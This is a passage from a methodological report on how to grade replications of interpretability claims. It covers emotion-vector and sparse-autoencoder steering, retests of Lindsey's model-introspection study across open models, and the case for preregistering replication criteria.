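A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, regardless of how steep the line is. Hong argues that a correlation of 0.962 shows even more consistent causal structure than the original 0.85, but Hong's line was almost flat. Steering with "content" changed the average score by −4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" changed it by +0.7. On the usual Elo scale, the original shifts would turn an even choice into a 77% preference for the steered activity with "blissful" and a 15% preference with "hostile". Hong's shifts would turn it into a 49.3% preference with "content" and a 50.1% preference with "hostile".

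The choice of vectors may also have raised the correlation. Hong steered with the 35 emotions that correlated most strongly with preference, whether positively or negatively, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range. Leaving out the middle of a range tends to increase a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same.

Hong attributes the small shifts to Llama's weaker preferences overall, with an Elo range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. That explains only a small part of the gap. The shift for the positive emotion was 46 times smaller than the original, and dividing by 3.6 still leaves it about 13 times smaller. Even 3.6 is probably too high, since it compares Llama's category averages with the scores of Claude's individual activities. The strength of the intervention may explain more. Hong steered at a single layer, while the original describes steering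 across "the same middle layers", and he acknowledges that this could affect the size of the shifts.

Hong attributes the reversed sign to the activities he added after a smaller trial. In that trial, which had four categories of activity, all ten vectors he tested had effects in the expected direction. The full experiment added four more categories, including misaligned and unsafe activities. He says positive steering raised Llama's preference for helpful activities but lowered its preference for harmful ones much more, which pulled the average down. If so, the average depends on how many harmful activities are on the list, and researchers should report pleasant and harmful activities separately. But "grateful" shifted the average by only +0.5 points in the small trial and −4.5 in the full one. Either shift would change an even choice by less than one percentage point, which is too little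 to matter for most purposes.

If positive emotions share one direction and negative emotions share its opposite, reversing that one relationship would flip nearly all the signs together. The reversal in 32 of 35 vectors therefore shouldn't be counted as 32 separate failures.

#### Grading the emotion claims

The claim that emotion vectors predict preferences carried over well. The correlation for "content" was 0.70, with a 90% interval of about 0.58 to 0.79, compared with 0.71 for "blissful" in Claude. If the claim is about language models in general, this result fully replicates it for any S below 0.58.

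The claim that steering with these vectors shifts preferences as expected failed as a general claim, though it remains untested for Claude. This verdict covers only preferences, and it is somewhat tentative because Hong reports no standard errors for the shifts and no comparison with random vectors. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports that when the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, was steered with emotion vectors from a different procedure, the emotion in its responses became more pronounced as the steering strength increased from 5 to 50. Emotion steering can therefore shift the tone of this model's writing in the expected direction.

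### Feature steering that depends on the setting

Ronge and colleagues' mixed result is harder to grade than Hong's because they reported mostly examples, while Hong's experiment had a number for every claim. They tested Anthropic's claims that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features and that researchers can steer a model with those features. They used open autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features per layer, compared with about 34 million in Anthropic's largest autoencoder.

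The coffee feature described earlier supports both claims. It responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee, and it worked in German and Japanese as well as English. But other features were much less predictable:

- **Strength:** With the prompt "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model wrote about baseball. A tennis feature changed this to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down.
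- **Layer:** Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 had the same description, "references to coffee", but behaved differently. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".
- **Context:** A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own.

Some features never did what their labels suggested. At coefficients of 2, 5 and 10, a feature labeled "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin, rather than a pigeon, as an example of a bird.

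A few clear examples are enough to show that some features can steer a model, and Ronge and colleagues found them. Showing that features steer reliably requires a success rate across a sample of features, prompts and strengths. The researchers state that they lacked the resources for a representative study, and they chose several examples to expose weaknesses. The failures they found show that not all features steer reliably, but they don't establish whether 20% or 80% do. The evidence on the size of the effect is therefore inconclusive, and calling the overall result "weaker" would suggest that someone had measured it.

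The tennis example also shows that direction can depend on strength. A replicator who tested only a coefficient of 1 would have reported that the feature doesn't produce tennis, and one who tested only 2 would have reported success. A claim about direction should therefore state the range of strengths where it is supposed to hold. Anthropic found that coefficients between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's general abilities, but Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect would also pass that test.

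### When the replication finds a stronger effect

A reliably larger effect in the same direction fully replicates the claim that the effect exists, and the grade should include a note about the size. If the claim was more specific, such as that a circuit recovers 87% of a behavior, a reliably higher value contradicts it. A higher score on a rerun, like the one the automated evaluator obtained for its circuit, can also come from a difference in measurement.

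A larger effect needs the same scrutiny as a smaller one, because the replicators may have used a stronger intervention or picked the best of many layers. Van der Ben and colleagues found a peak valence correlation of 0.83, slightly above the original 0.81, but they searched 40 layers to find it and used different human ratings, so we can't conclude that the small Gemma model represents valence better than Claude does.

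The grader checks the sign of an effect before comparing its size. Hong's correlation of −0.962 is further from zero than 0.85, but it supports the opposite of the original claim, so it can't count as a stronger replication.

Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 for arousal, compared with 0.66 in the original, but does not count the result as replicated. The match appeared only in late layers and with all 171 emotions. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. The result is better treated as two claims. The match between arousal and human ratings fully replicated in a new model under the original conditions, but the broader claim that arousal is a stable axis of the model's emotion space did not hold up.

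## Grading one finding: replications of model introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models can sometimes notice when an experimenter changes their activations. Researchers have since retested the finding on more than a dozen open models. The results range from no successes in 400 trials to models reporting the change in over half of their coherent answers. The retests are preprints and online posts, and it isn't clear whether any has passed peer review.

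### The original study

Lindsey computed a concept vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activations after a request to talk about the word and subtracting the average for 100 other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. He asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added a concept vector at one layer while the model read the question and answered.

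An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to notice a thought and named the right concept. The claim also could not come after the concept had appeared in the answer, because a model steered toward "bread" may write about bread without having noticed the thought, and could then work out from its own text that something was wrong.

Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and injection strength. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. If 20% means 10 successes in 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Choosing the best setting also tends to inflate the estimate. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with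 a true rate of up to about 3%.

A separate experiment tested intentional control of internal states. Lindsey asked models to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely their activations aligned with that word's concept vector. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Lindsey notes that this ability may not require introspective awareness, so this result needs its own grade.

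The study therefore makes four claims:

1. Detection: models report an injection more often when there is one.
2. Identification: they also name the injected concept.
3. Introspection: the report comes from the model recognizing something about its own internal state.
4. Intentional control: telling a model to think about a word strengthens the word's representation.

The third claim is an explanation, while the others are measurements or causal effects. Lindsey claims only that models sometimes succeed at detection and identification, so a reasonable smallest effect of interest for both is 5 percentage points above the false-positive rate. This threshold was chosen after the results were known, so the grades below are only illustrative.

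Outsiders can't access Claude's activations, so their retests are all generalization tests of Lindsey's broader conclusion about "modern large language models".

### Two small retests

In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Vogel (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on two concepts, "cat" and "bread". Vogel injected the vector for each concept while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, then removed it before asking the question. This design is stricter than Lindsey's because the vector can't directly affect the answer.

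The model's sampled answer was that it noticed nothing, so Vogel measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. This gives an exact probability for each prompt, so there is no number of trials to report. Injecting "cat" raised the probability from 0.15% to 0.52%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 0.19%. Vogel then expanded the prompt with an explanation of how a model could introspect and a summary of Lindsey's study. With that prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability from 0.76% to 53%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20%.

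The effects are far below the 5-point threshold with the short prompt and far above it with the long one. But two concepts are too few to generalize from, so the detection result is inconclusive. Identification was weaker still, with "cat" reaching only about 0.5% even when Vogel wrote most of the answer and left the model to fill in the concept.

An independent researcher then tried Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model, and reported that the finding did not replicate. The test used two concepts ("love" and text in all capitals), five strengths and two prompts, with 20 trials per setting. To fit the model on rented hardware, the researcher used compressed weights, which store each number less precisely. None of the 400 injection trials met Lindsey's standard for success, and none of the 80 control trials gave a false positive. At low strengths the text was coherent but the concept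 didn't appear, and at high strengths the model produced nonsense that repeated the concept.

### What 20 trials can rule out

If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True success rate | No successes in 20 trials | No successes in 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 36% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% |

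Zero successes in 20 trials is therefore strong evidence against a 20% success rate at that setting, but weak evidence against a 5% rate. It rules out rates above about 14%. Ruling out a 5% rate would take 59 trials with no successes.

Pooling all 400 trials gives strong evidence only against a success rate of 5% at every setting, which would almost never produce 400 failures. Lindsey's successes were concentrated around one layer and two strengths, so there is little reason to expect the same rate everywhere. If only one of the 20 combinations works, the 380 trials at other combinations provide no evidence about it.

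A larger study of the same model suggests that the null result was due to the choice of layer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. The model named the right concept in 12.9% of coherent answers when they injected it at layer 30, but in only 0.7% at layer 80. The null result came mostly from layer 84, with further checks at layers 70, 90 and 100. If the true rate were 0.7%, there would be no correct answers in 20 trials 87% of the time, and none in 400 trials 6% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible, and the smaller study doesn't settle whether the model can do the task at all.

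### Larger retests

Lederman and Mahowald ran 26,272 injection trials on Llama 3.1 405B and 61,575 on Qwen3-235B, another large open model. The detection rate, whether or not the model named the right concept, peaked at 31.7% of coherent answers in Llama and 53.9% in Qwen. Neither model gave a false positive, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 50 control trials on Llama and 30 on Qwen, so the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 6% and 10%. Those rates would still be far below the peak detection rates.

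Correct identification peaked at 12.9% in Llama and 13.9% in Qwen, about two-thirds of Lindsey's 20%. The difference is not significant (z is between 1.1 and 1.3), mainly because Lindsey's estimate comes from so few trials. The rates also aren't fully comparable, because Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers, which Lindsey counted as failures, and told their automated grader to be very lenient about related words.

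Their results support grading detection and identification separately. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", whatever the injected concept. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection barely changed, but at later layers the answers mentioned the right concept much less often. Models seem to detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and continued steering then often supplies the right word.

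Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found Lindsey's pattern of few false positives and a substantial detection rate in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B. The pattern largely held in Gemma 3 27B, but Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. The prompt may matter, since Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a signal in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model after giving it a document in favor of introspection.

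*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts. Lindsey is a co-author, so this isn't an independent check. At one injection strength, the model detected 10.8% of injections and also named the concept in 4.6% of trials, with no false positives. The version of Gemma without assistant training reported an injection in about 40% of trials, twice Lindsey's headline rate, but it did so equally often when there was no injection, so it wasn't detecting injections.

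Detection also varied widely between concepts. Macar and colleagues put 258 of their 500 concepts in a group with detection rates below 32%. If Llama 3.1 405B has a similar split, two concepts chosen at random would both come from the harder group about a quarter of the time.

### Intentional control in Gemma 3 27B

A separate retest on Gemma 3 27B covered only intentional control. It paired 50 words with 50 sentences and added a condition in which the prompt never mentioned the word, for 5,050 generated sentences in total. Like Claude, Gemma represented a word more strongly when told to think about it.

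The effect was small relative to the spread of the measurements. Lindsey had compared each word's representation with those of unrelated words, and in Claude the target word stood out from them. In Gemma, the target word almost always fell within one standard deviation of the average for 99 unrelated words.

However, when the researcher compared each word with itself under different instructions, the difference was clear in the second half of the network. The retest may also understate the effect. It excluded 712 of the 2,500 "think" sentences because the model had not copied them exactly. Usually the model had worked the word into the sentence, so these are plausibly the cases where the word was most strongly represented.

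The size of the effect also depended on how it was measured. The researcher used a second network to turn activations into written descriptions, and an automated judge scored how clearly each description referred to the word. For a subset of 8 words and 16 sentences, the average score was 54 out of 100 when the model was told to think about the word and 1 when it was told not to.

If the smallest effect of interest is one standard deviation of the unrelated words, the result on Lindsey's measure counts as direction-only agreement. With a lower threshold, it could count as a weaker replication. Lindsey also found that a word stays above baseline when the model is told not to think about it. In Gemma, such a word was barely above the level for a word the prompt never mentioned.

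### Control questions and the push toward "yes"

To test whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models did not say "yes" more often.

*Introspection or entropy?* argues that counting answers can miss such a bias. Suppose an injection raises the model's score for "yes" by 3 relative to its score for "no" on every question, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 20. If the probability of "yes" starts at 1% on the detection question, it rises to 17%. If it starts at 0.001% on a control question about breathing underwater, it rises to only 0.02%, so the experimenter will almost certainly never see a "yes" there, and the control will appear to show no bias.

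The study therefore compared shifts in the score gap across 14 open models, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. On average, injection shifted the gap no further toward "yes" for the detection question than for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". The average difference was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. The difference varied greatly between models, from +4.14 in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one.

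That interval is too narrow for a conclusion about models in general. With each model counted once, the four most extreme results alone imply an interval of at least ±1 around the average. In some models, detection also clearly moved more than the control questions, which the average doesn't show. The evidence for a general bias is therefore mixed, but the criticism of Lindsey's control is sound.

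Vogel's results look different when measured by the score gap instead of by probability. Vogel also asked unrelated questions with the long prompt, and the "cat" injection raised the probability of "yes" from about 0.001% to 0.005%. That is a shift of roughly 1.6 in the score gap, compared with 5.0 on the detection question, so a general push toward "yes" could explain perhaps a third of the detection shift. The same calculation weakens another of Vogel's conclusions. Replacing the explanation of introspection with filler text of equal length cut the final probability of "yes" from 53% to 4%, which Vogel took as evidence that the explanation itself helped. But the filler prompt also started much lower, at 0.02%, and its shift was 5.4, so the explanation mostly made the model more likely to say "yes" before any injection.

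#### Harder control questions

Questions about geography differ from the detection question in more than their baseline. They don't mention experiments or internal states, so a model might resist a push on them and still give in on a stranger question. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept Lindsey's framing and changed what they asked. With injection at layer 30, Qwen3-235B gave these answers:

| Question | Share of "yes" answers |
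|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 53.9% |
| Do you have hands you can feel? | 29% |
| Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | 16.3% |

The first figure averages several strengths and the other two come from the highest strength, so the comparison is approximate. Subtracting the figure for the cow question leaves an effect of about 38 points, and subtracting the figure for the hands question leaves about 25. Both are well above the 5-point threshold.

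At many other layers, the effect disappeared under a different control. Lederman and Mahowald showed the model a conversation with another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into the other model. The model had no evidence either way, but at these layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. Detection therefore replicates at some layers, while at others the "yes" answers are probably a bias created by the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald chose the layers for their later experiments after seeing this control, so a fresh test at those layers would be more convincing.

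A control is useful only if the grader checks what its result means. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether 1 + 1 = 3 under various injections. The score gap on this question averaged about zero and had a correlation of 0.999 with the gap on the detection question. The paper treats this as evidence against a "yes" bias, but by its own definition of the score, the control failed. A gap of zero means that "yes" and "no" were equally likely, when a working model should strongly favor "no", and the correlation means that injection moved both gaps together.

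#### Unusual prompts

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injections in these trials. When given a third option, that the text had been manipulated, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

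### Grades for each retest

| Retest | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogel, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Detection | Inconclusive | "Yes" became more likely for both concepts, but two are too few |
| Vogel, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Identification | Inconclusive | The right word reached about 0.5%, again with only two concepts |
| Null result, Llama 3.1 405B | Identification | Inconclusive | 20 trials per setting can't rule out 5%, and the layers were probably poor choices |
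| Lederman and Mahowald, two models | Detection | Full replication at some layers | About 25 points remain after the hardest control reported at layer 30 in Qwen |
| Lederman and Mahowald, two models | Identification | Full replication, tentatively | Rates of 12.9% and 13.9% are compatible with 20%, but the scoring differed |
| Singh and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Detection | Full replication | Few false positives and a higher detection rate than Claude's |
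| Singh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | Detection | Failed replication | Almost no reports of injection at any setting |
| Singh and colleagues, several models | Introspection: models tell injections from unusual prompts | Failed replication | Models confused the two even with a separate option for each |
| *Introspection or entropy?*, 14 models | Introspection: injection moves detection more than unrelated questions | Inconclusive | The average is near zero, but models differ greatly in both directions |
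| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Detection | Weaker replication | 10.8% at the strength reported, without false positives; not independent |
| Retest of Gemma 3 27B | Intentional control | Direction-only agreement | The effect is smaller than the spread among unrelated words |

The grade for Macar and colleagues is also tentative because the 10.8% figure comes from a lower injection strength than the one that worked best in their main experiments. The failure to tell injections from unusual prompts is evidence against a narrower claim than the one Lindsey made, because he never ran that test.

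### The best replies to the critics

The detection measurement has replicated in several open models, so the dispute is mainly about the explanation. The simplest alternative is that some concept vectors happen to point toward "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by steering with the difference between two concept vectors, and then with its exact opposite. If one direction controlled the answer, at most one of the two should trigger a report. Both did for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

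Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. In Gemma, features in later layers promote the default answer, "no". Features in earlier layers respond to many different injections and suppress those later features, which lets the model say "yes". Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose only from 0% to 7.3%. If the removal had just made the model more willing to say "yes" in general, the two rates should have risen by more similar amounts.

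Lederman and Mahowald most directly answer the argument about score gaps. They estimated the odds of "yes" at each layer, including on trials where the model answered "no". Injection greatly raised the odds on the detection question, but on unrelated questions it left them at or below their usual level through most of the network. So in these two large models, injection didn't push equally toward "yes" on every question. It may still do so in the smaller models that *Introspection or entropy?* tested.

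None of these replies shows that the model recognizes its own state in the sense of the third claim. The mechanism could be a detector for unusual activity, as Lindsey himself suggested. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which reports a similar circuit in three model families, argues that such a detector can count as introspection. On that view, the model's report must depend on the internal change, and it must not rely on the model reading its own output or be a direct translation of the change into an answer.

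Singh and colleagues require more evidence because, they point out, a simple rule could report tampering whenever the activations grew too large, without representing anything about the model's own state. By their standard, the introspection claim is still inconclusive. Passing their three-way test wouldn't settle it, because a model could learn to recognize the signature of an injection in the same simple way. They want experiments in which introspection and a simple rule predict different reports, supported by evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the network.

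## Fixing the criteria in advance

The introspection retests were graded using a 5-point threshold chosen after the results were in, so a reader can't tell whether the results influenced the choice. Preregistration removes that doubt because the replicators publish a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and grading criteria before they see any results.

*The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026) found that researchers replicating studies in that field often leave their criteria for success unstated or rely on expert judgment without a decision rule. It recommends stating the criteria before examining the results.

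### A plan for a steering replication

The invented steering study found that a vector raised admissions of uncertainty by 0.30, with a standard error of 0.08. A team about to repeat it could register this plan:

| Entry | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding the published vector makes the model admit uncertainty more often on questions it can't answer |
| Model | The same released version as in the original study, always writing the most probable next token |
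| Prompts | 1,600 new questions from 160 templates, with 80 templates for tuning and 80 for the test |
| Search range | 10 layers and 4 strengths. Among settings that keep at least 90% of tuning answers coherent, use the one with the largest rise |
| Controls | 20 random vectors of the same length, and a vector known to change the model's tone, to check the code |
| Outcome | Admission rate with the vector minus the average rate with random vectors. Incoherent answers count as no admission |
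| Smallest effect of interest (S) | 0.10, because a smaller rise would not justify using the method |
| Stopping rule | Run all 800 test questions, then analyze them once |
| Grades | The four questions given earlier, with a 90% interval from resampling templates and a two-sided 5% test of the difference from the original |
| Deviations | Date and explain every change, and report the result with and without it |

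The team fills in the entries from top to bottom because each depends on those above it. The number of questions also depends on S. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within templates, 800 test questions give a standard error of about 0.024. A vector that does nothing would then fail clearly about 99% of the time.

The stopping rule matters because a team that keeps checking will eventually get a significant result by chance. If it tests for significance at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, its false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

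Few teams follow a plan exactly, so a good plan lists which changes are acceptable. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a language-model study registered on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, allowed one change of graphics card and driver before the first replication run. Any later change would have stopped the study. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) was less strict. It added two experimental conditions after earlier results were in, recording them in dated amendments without changing the acceptance criteria. But the conditions that counted as primary were chosen only after both sets of results were known, so the choice of headline result was not preregistered.

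### The same data under different boundaries

Suppose the team runs the test, and the model admits uncertainty on 40% of the questions with random vectors and on 440 of 800, or 55%, with the published vector. The rise is 15 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 11 to 19. Another 80 of the steered answers are incoherent. If the team drops them, the rate becomes 440 of 720, or 61%, and the rise becomes 21 points.

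| S | Incoherent answers count as no admission | Incoherent answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Full replication | Full replication |
| 0.15 | Inconclusive | Full replication |
| 0.20 | Direction-only agreement | Inconclusive |

Someone could defend every cell in this table. A team that hoped to confirm the result might argue that an incoherent answer isn't evidence about uncertainty, while a skeptic might argue that a useful method needs a rise of 0.20. Under the registered plan, the grade is "full replication", though at half the original size. Even that grade depends on the choice of a two-sided difference test. The z of 1.8 is below the two-sided cutoff of 1.96 but above the one-sided cutoff of 1.645, so a one-sided test would have made the grade "weaker replication".

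*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim which misses a preregistered bar "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". That holds only if the plan also fixes how near misses will be graded. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) registered a predicted range of scores for each of 12 tasks, averaged over six models. All 12 scores were above their ranges, but the paper grades six as falsified and six as partially confirmed. One of the partially confirmed tasks had a predicted maximum of 0.05 and a score of 0.112. If the only grades had been "inside" and "outside" the range, all 12 would have been misses. The paper does report that two of its negative controls failed, one of them with a score of 0.473 against a predicted maximum of 0.05.

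*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how different models represent the same data, has a better rule for near misses. When a clear trend misses a preregistered threshold, the paper reports both the failed test and the size of the trend.

### Searching for a layer and strength

A replicator who doesn't know the right layer and strength has to search for them. If the vector does nothing and the team tests 40 independent settings at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is:

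1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

If each of the 40 settings has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck, two will on average. If the settings were independent, the chance of at least one appearing to work would be 87%. Neighboring layers tend to give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but it is still far above 5%.

Searching too little causes the opposite error. If four of the 40 settings work and the team tries three at random, it misses all four 72% of the time. Too low a strength can also hide an effect. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have known quirks. In an informal check, it found that using the lowest strength in each model family tended to suppress high steering scores, while using the highest did not inflate low ones.

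If the setting is chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another, as recommended earlier, the false-positive rate stays at 5% however many settings were tried, because only the single test on fresh prompts counts as evidence. The two sets need different templates. Otherwise, some of the chance patterns that favored the setting in the first set will also appear in the second.

The tuning set also has to be large enough to find the right setting. Suppose only one of the 40 settings works, with a true effect of 0.10. With the plan's 800 tuning questions, that setting would score highest about 95% of the time. With 200 questions from 20 templates, it would score highest less than half the time, so the team would usually go on to test a setting that does nothing.

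The alternative is to test all 40 settings on the same prompts with a stricter cutoff, 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. This also controls false positives, but it would reduce an 80% chance of detecting an effect to about 30%. Splitting the prompts is better when new prompts are easy to get.

A result obtained with tuned settings supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) chose a task, layer and steering strength on calibration data, then tested them on 64 new prompts. The paper notes that the result doesn't show how often steering succeeds across tasks or layers, because the researchers picked settings with a strong effect.

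#### A search range that was almost too narrow

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used this split on a much larger scale. They studied calculations in which a model gets one plus or minus sign wrong and everything else right. Using 1,000 discovery cases from five open models, they chose the layers that seemed to write the sign, a "minus" direction to subtract at those layers, and numerical pass marks for their predictions. They froze these choices in git, a system that records every version of a file, before scoring 2,253 held-out cases.

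In Qwen 2.5 72B, a replicator who had registered only single-layer tests at strengths up to 2 would have missed the effect and reported a null result. Subtracting the direction in those tests flipped at most one of 143 wrong signs. When Agarwal and colleagues subtracted it at two layers with a strength of 3, they flipped 11 of the 39 signs that were wrongly negative. They credit the second layer, but the strength also rose, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

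In Phi-4, the effect barely appeared at any ordinary strength. The main test flipped 5 of 122 held-out signs on one task and 3 of 68 on the other, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted. They disclose that they then raised the strength to 5, 8 and 12 in the single-layer tests on discovery cases, flipping 12 of 57 signs at the highest strength. Without a registered upper limit, a replicator could keep raising the strength until an effect appeared and call that a success.

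### What other interpretability studies fixed

Of the 29 predictions that Agarwal and colleagues scored, 23 passed. They attribute the misses in Gemma to the sites they had frozen for scoring, and the one in Qwen to a reversed sign convention. Both explanations may be right, but the benefit of freezing the rules is that the misses still count.

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, preregistered a rule much like the grades used here. Holonomy measures how far a small frame of reference rotates when carried around a loop in a model's activation space. Richards predicted more of it in planes spanned by two active sparse-autoencoder features than in planes that paired an active feature with an inactive one. The verdict depended on where the confidence interval fell relative to a threshold:

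- Corroborated: entirely above it.
- Falsified: entirely below it.
- Inconclusive: on both sides of it.
- Undefined: the planned comparison was impossible.

The verdict was "falsified", and the effect was in the opposite direction to the prediction, with a difference of −0.29 on a log scale and a 95% interval of −0.44 to −0.15. A second prediction, about the order of three types of plane, was graded "undefined" because too few planes could be matched. Having that option kept Richards from forcing a verdict. The weakness is that "falsified" would also cover a reliable effect in the predicted direction that was too small, which this report grades as direction-only agreement.

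*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) wrote out three possible conclusions before extending a comparison of automated scoring methods from 40 neurons to 400. This helps because researchers can soften a conclusion after seeing the results as easily as they can move a threshold. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) labels each analysis by when the researchers specified it, including one they added after inspecting the confirmation results. Readers can then give the later analyses less weight.

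### Registered reports

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people use "preregistration" for plans both with and without peer review. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan first, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. After the experiment, reviewers check whether the team followed the plan and whether the conclusions fit the data. They can't reject the paper for a null result, but they can reject it if quality checks show that the experiment was uninformative.

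The main advantage for a replication is that original authors and critics can object to the search range or to S before anyone knows which grade the objection would favor. The drawback is having to wait for the review. Tyner and colleagues compromised in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* by having each plan peer reviewed inside the project. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, argue for full registered reports in language research. Machine learning researchers have so far tried preregistration mainly at workshops. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several workshops at major conferences that accepted only preregistered work.

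### Does preregistration improve research?

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned researchers to preregister and then tracked how well their findings replicated. The existing studies compare research that happened to be preregistered with research that wasn't.

Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary publications reported significant results, compared with 44% of the hypotheses tested in registered reports. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 clinical trials (57%) showed a benefit before registration became a requirement in 2000, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) afterward. One would expect both differences if advance plans prevent selective reporting. But researchers may choose registered reports when they already expect a null result, and clinical trials may have changed in other ways around 2000.

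The evidence for preregistration without peer review is weaker. Toth and colleagues (2021) found significant results in 48% of preregistered studies and 66% of others, while van den Akker and colleagues (2023) found similar rates in both groups. Van den Akker's team also counted many minor hypotheses that the papers' introductions and discussions never mentioned, and authors have less reason to manipulate the results for those. Registered reports probably lead to more published null results. None of these studies shows that preregistered findings replicate more often.

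### The Protzko dispute

In a study by Protzko and colleagues (2023), four laboratories tested 16 new findings using large samples, preregistration and open methods. According to the abstract, reprinted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), 86% of replication attempts gave significant results. When one laboratory repeated another's finding, the effect was 97% of its original size. Protzko and colleagues claimed that this high rate of replication justifies confidence in these practices.

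It also stated that the team had preregistered all its analyses, including those for the project as a whole. Bak-Coleman and Devezer disputed this in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. They showed that the team had registered a plan to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The team found no support for this "decline effect" and moved most of those results to the paper's supplement. The plan did not cover the replicability analysis that the paper's title refers to.

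The missing definition mattered because the paper measured replicability in an unusual way, counting laboratories' replications of their own findings as well as replications by other laboratories. Jessica, a computer scientist who writes for a statistics blog, searched the project's public files and found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, neither of which appeared to describe the main analysis.

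*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, writes that the investigation took more than seven months and that the journal enlisted her as a reviewer near the end. The retraction notice cites the lack of preregistration for the title claim, and the selection of outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The authors responded, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors", as quoted by Hill (2024) in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*. Commenters on Jessica's post disagreed about whether the journal had invited a revision or was only willing to consider a new paper. No new version appears to have been published.

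The retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings are false or that preregistration is useless. Critics could prove the mismatch because the plan was public. But the journal had published the paper with the false statement, so a registration protects readers only if somebody compares it with the finished paper.

### Objections

Some researchers worry that preregistration will hold back exploration. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) considers directly copying epidemiology's practice probably impractical, because model development is inherently exploratory. In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), one enthusiast seemed concerned that the proposed protocol would not have suited an earlier analysis that led to important insights about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. This concern is a good reason not to require preregistration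 for discovery, but it applies much less to replications, which test an existing claim. Replicators can still explore if they label what they add.

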